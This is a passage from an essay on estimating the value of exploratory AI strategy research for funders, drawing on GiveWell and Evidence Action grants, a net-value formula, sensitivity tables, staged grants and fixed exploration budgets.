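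Calculating how much money a finding would move doesn't capture the value of some findings. In 2018 GiveWell estimated that a survey of vitamin A deficiency was worth about 14 times cash, but didn't model a survey of beneficiaries' preferences in as much detail. The preferences survey later changed how GiveWell compares health with income. According to Brown, GiveWell had valued preventing a young child's death 47 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year, and raised this to 100 times.

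### Putting an estimate together

AI strategy lacks most of the numbers that GiveWell starts with, but a funder can use the same structure. She should estimate the net value of an exploratory project as:

net value = m + (p × a × g) − (h × L) − c

Here m is the project's value for choosing among the actions she is already considering, which is the ordinary VOI. The probability of a discovery is p, the chance that someone adopts the find is a, and the gain if they do is g. The chance that the project produces a misleading find is h, and the resulting loss is L. Finally, c is the good that the money and time would have done elsewhere, so all the terms are in the same units.

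Suppose a project has no value for the existing menu and a 0.1 chance of a find. A find has a 0.5 chance of adoption and would gain 30, the same as intervention C did. There is also a 0.02 chance of a misleading find that costs 10, and the project itself costs 0.5. Then:

net value = 0 + (0.1 × 0.5 × 30) − (0.02 × 10) − 0.5 = 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.8

The project is worth funding on these guesses. It breaks even when the discovery probability is 0.7/15, or about 0.047.

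The gain needs the most care. It should be the average improvement over what people would otherwise do, counted only for the years in which the find can still help. If there is a 50% chance that someone else would have found the same thing in time, as GiveWell assumed for its incubator, the gain falls to 15 and the net value to 0.05. The gain also has to be an average rather than a typical value. If nine finds in ten are worth 10 and the tenth is worth 210, the average is 30, but a funder who entered the typical 10 would get a net value of −0.2 and turn the project down.

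Adoption and gain may also depend on each other. Suppose half of all finds are worth 50 if adopted, but have only a 0.2 chance of adoption because they require people to change so much. The other half are worth 10 if adopted and have a 0.8 chance. The average gain is still 30 and the average chance of adoption is still 0.5, but the expected value of a find falls from 15 to 9, which lowers the net value to 0.2.

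### Which inputs decide the answer?

The table changes one input at a time. The ranges are invented but meant to be wide where a funder of AI strategy research would have little evidence.

| Input | First guess | Break-even | Possible range | Net value over that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery probability | 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.01 to 0.3 | −0.55 to 3.8 |
| Chance of adoption | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.1 to 1.7 |
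| Gain | 30 | 14 | 5 to 200 | −0.45 to 9.3 |
| Chance of a misleading find | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.005 to 0.1 | 0.95 to 0 |
| Loss from a misleading find | 10 | 50 | 2 to 500 | 0.96 to −9 |
| Cost | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.9 to 0.6 |

The net value depends on the product of the discovery probability, the chance of adoption and the gain, so halving any one of them cuts it from 0.8 to 0.05. The funder might be more wrong about some of these than others. She can ask the people who would have to adopt a find whether they would consider it, but she has much less to go on for the gain. Small errors also compound, so if all three guesses are about 29 per cent too high, the project only breaks even.

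For most projects the harm hardly matters, since doubling it lowers the net value only from 0.8 to 0.6. It decides the answer for the few projects where a misleading or dangerous finding could do very great damage. A funder should therefore check whether a project is one of these before filling in the rest of the formula.

The funder knows the cost better than any other input, but it matters least. Cutting the budget by a tenth would raise the net value by only 0.05. She would usually gain more by asking for a result that would be useful even if the search fails, such as an answer to a question about an action she is already considering. If that answer were worth 0.3, the break-even probability of discovery would fall from 0.047 to about 0.027.

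### Where the guesses can come from

A funder can start with a reference class, a set of similar projects whose results she knows. If there have been about 100 AI strategy projects, a strict count of past finds suggests a discovery probability below 0.03, and a loose count suggests 0.1. The break-even probability of 0.047 lies between them. But the strict count includes only major finds, which bring larger gains. If the gain from a major find were 100, the project would break even at a probability of 0.014.

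Reference classes are better at correcting plans. Evidence Action's incubator planned to pilot six programmes with its first grant. By December 2021 it had launched two, was testing a third, and had about $2.3 million left. It fell short partly because work on the third programme had taken up the staff who were supposed to look for new ideas. A small AI strategy team that finds something promising could easily have the same problem, so a funder should ask who will keep looking for new ideas.

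A funder can also write down forecasts before the work starts. GiveWell published forecasts with its 2018 grant, giving a 30 per cent chance that the incubator would lead to no new top charity by the end of 2023, and a 10 per cent chance that it would lead to one more than twice as good as the existing ones. In the 2021 renewal, GiveWell gave a 70 per cent chance of finding at least $40 million in good opportunities by the end of 2025. Anyone can check forecasts like these because each includes a result and a date.

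A funder can learn little about an adviser's accuracy from one forecast, but soon learns more from a series. Suppose one adviser says that each project has a 0.05 chance of a find and another says 0.2. If one project finds nothing, that favours the first adviser by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. After ten such failures in a row, the ratio is nearly 6 to 1, and after twenty it is about 31 to 1. This works only if the advisers make a forecast for each project and agree beforehand on what will count as a find.

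### Small first grants

A funder can rely less on her first guesses by paying for a project in stages. The incubator's 2018 plan was to examine about 11 ideas for roughly $20,000 each and then pilot six for about $450,000 each, a total of $2.9 million. Piloting all 11 would have cost nearly $5 million. GiveWell is taking a similar approach to the footbridges. The pilot will test whether anyone can coordinate construction with cash transfers, and a rigorous trial of the effects would make sense only after that.

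Suppose the earlier project, which costs 0.5, can start with a grant of 0.1. Half of such projects have no chance of producing a discovery, and the funder can tell which ones after the first stage. She then pays the other 0.4 only half the time, so her expected cost falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the net value rises from 0.8 to 1. Staging can also make a project worth funding when it otherwise wouldn't be. With a discovery probability of 0.04, the net value is −0.1 if the funder pays for everything at once and 0.1 if she pays in stages.

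A funder who pays in stages would do better to pay for the whole project at the start if the first stage leads her to stop more than about 15 per cent of the productive projects. This is a real danger in exploratory work, where an important idea may look weak after a month. At the first review, the funder should therefore check whether the researcher has found a question worth pursuing, rather than an answer.

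The funder should write the stopping rule before she sees any results, because she will find it harder to stop once she knows the researchers and has praised the project. The rule might end the grant after six months unless two outside readers can name an action or consideration that was not on her original list. She should also specify what would justify more money. For example, GiveWell added a grant to its trial of home delivery of a diarrhoea treatment, to track families for a full year, after the researchers warned that the effect might fade. Early results suggest that the effect does fade.

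A funder can stop a project without dropping the idea. Evidence Action's incubator chose a programme to test and treat pregnant women for syphilis in Liberia. It cost more than planned, and GiveWell's *Evidence Action — Liberia Syphilis Screening and Treatment in Pregnancy Exit Grant* (April 2024) sets out a final payment of $1.2 million. The same idea did better in Zambia, where GiveWell's *Evidence Action — Syphilis Screening and Treatment in Pregnancy in Zambia* (July 2025) reports that more women were being tested and treated than expected. An AI policy that fails in one legislature may also be worth trying in another.

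### A record of what each project added

To learn from her grants, a funder needs to know which actions and considerations she already had in mind before each one. She can list these before a report arrives, along with any others she expects the researchers to propose. Anything in the report that isn't on her list is new to her. Without the list, she will believe in hindsight that she already knew most of it. GiveWell's programme director could tell that the footbridges were a surprise because she remembered expecting something else, but a funder won't be able to rely on memory after several years and dozens of grants.

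For each new item, the record should show who adopted it, what they would have done otherwise and whether it later proved mistaken. It should also include projects that found nothing. It should record changes in what the funder values too, because otherwise a project like the preferences survey would appear to have no result.

Someone other than the researchers should check the entries, because the researchers have an incentive to report that they found something. After reviewing its grants to five health programmes that work through governments, GiveWell (2026) decided to talk to more people in those countries and to look for independent ways to verify what its grantees report. For a strategy project, an independent checker might ask an official whether a paper changed her plans, without telling her who commissioned the check.

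### Setting aside a fixed share

A funder could commit a fixed share of her budget to exploration instead of calculating the value of every project. Similarly, in the simplest method for bandit problems, the player takes the best-looking option, say, 90 per cent of the time and tries one at random the other 10 per cent.

The next table shows how much the exact share of the budget spent on searching matters. It assumes a budget of 100 units. Each unit spent on searching produces one find, and each remaining unit goes to the best option available. The figures are the expected value per unit of the whole budget for the two distributions used earlier, each with an average of 2.

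| Share spent on searching | Pareto, no option yet | Exponential, no option yet | Pareto, existing option worth 5 | Pareto, existing option worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| 33% | 6.8 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 6.3 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 7.3 |

Spending 20 per cent of the budget on searching comes within about 7 per cent of the best result in every column. A funder who doesn't know which column she is in would therefore lose little by choosing that share, and could lose everything by choosing zero. But the table favours searching because it assumes that every unit spent on it finds something. If only one unit in twenty did, a funder with an option worth 10 who spent a fifth of her budget on searching would get about 8.1 per unit. A fixed share is therefore risky when finds are rare and the existing options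 are good.

Setting aside a fixed share of the budget for exploratory projects works better than calculating each project's value when the calculations are mostly guesswork. Suppose half of all exploratory proposals have a net value of 0.8 and the other half −0.4. Funding all of them yields 0.2 per proposal. If the funder evaluates each proposal and identifies each kind correctly only 55 per cent of the time, funding those she judges worthwhile yields 0.13 per proposal received, because she rejects too many good ones. She would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time to do better than funding everything.

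If she can afford only half the proposals, even the weak calculation helps, because the ones that pass are worth 0.26 each on average, compared with 0.2 for a random selection. So she can use the fixed share to decide how much to spend on exploration and the estimates to decide which projects to fund. The fixed share also keeps exploration from losing funding each year to projects whose benefits are easier to describe.

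Real organisations give some idea of what share of their resources people devote to exploration. Brown reports that GiveWell directs 10 to 20 per cent of its funding to research and evaluation, though much of that goes to measuring known programmes. According to its metrics report for 2025, GiveWell has also invested in a team that studies areas it hasn't traditionally covered. *Exploit or Explore?* concludes that large scientific laboratories explored extensively, and that their output and citations would have fallen substantially if they hadn't. Laboratories usually see results much sooner than AI strategists do, so this finding supports devoting some share to exploration but doesn't indicate how much.

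A rule of thumb may be enough for small decisions. A commenter on *When To Find More Information* suggests investigating further if it would take less than a tenth of the time at stake and has about an even chance of changing your mind. This rule would reject nearly all exploratory projects, including the one with a net value of 0.8, because few of them have an even chance of changing anyone's mind.

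A separate calculation is worth doing when a single project would use up much of the exploration budget, could produce dangerous findings, or might finish too late to affect the decision it is meant to inform. A fixed share can't protect the funder in those cases because it doesn't reflect how large the loss from one bad project could be.
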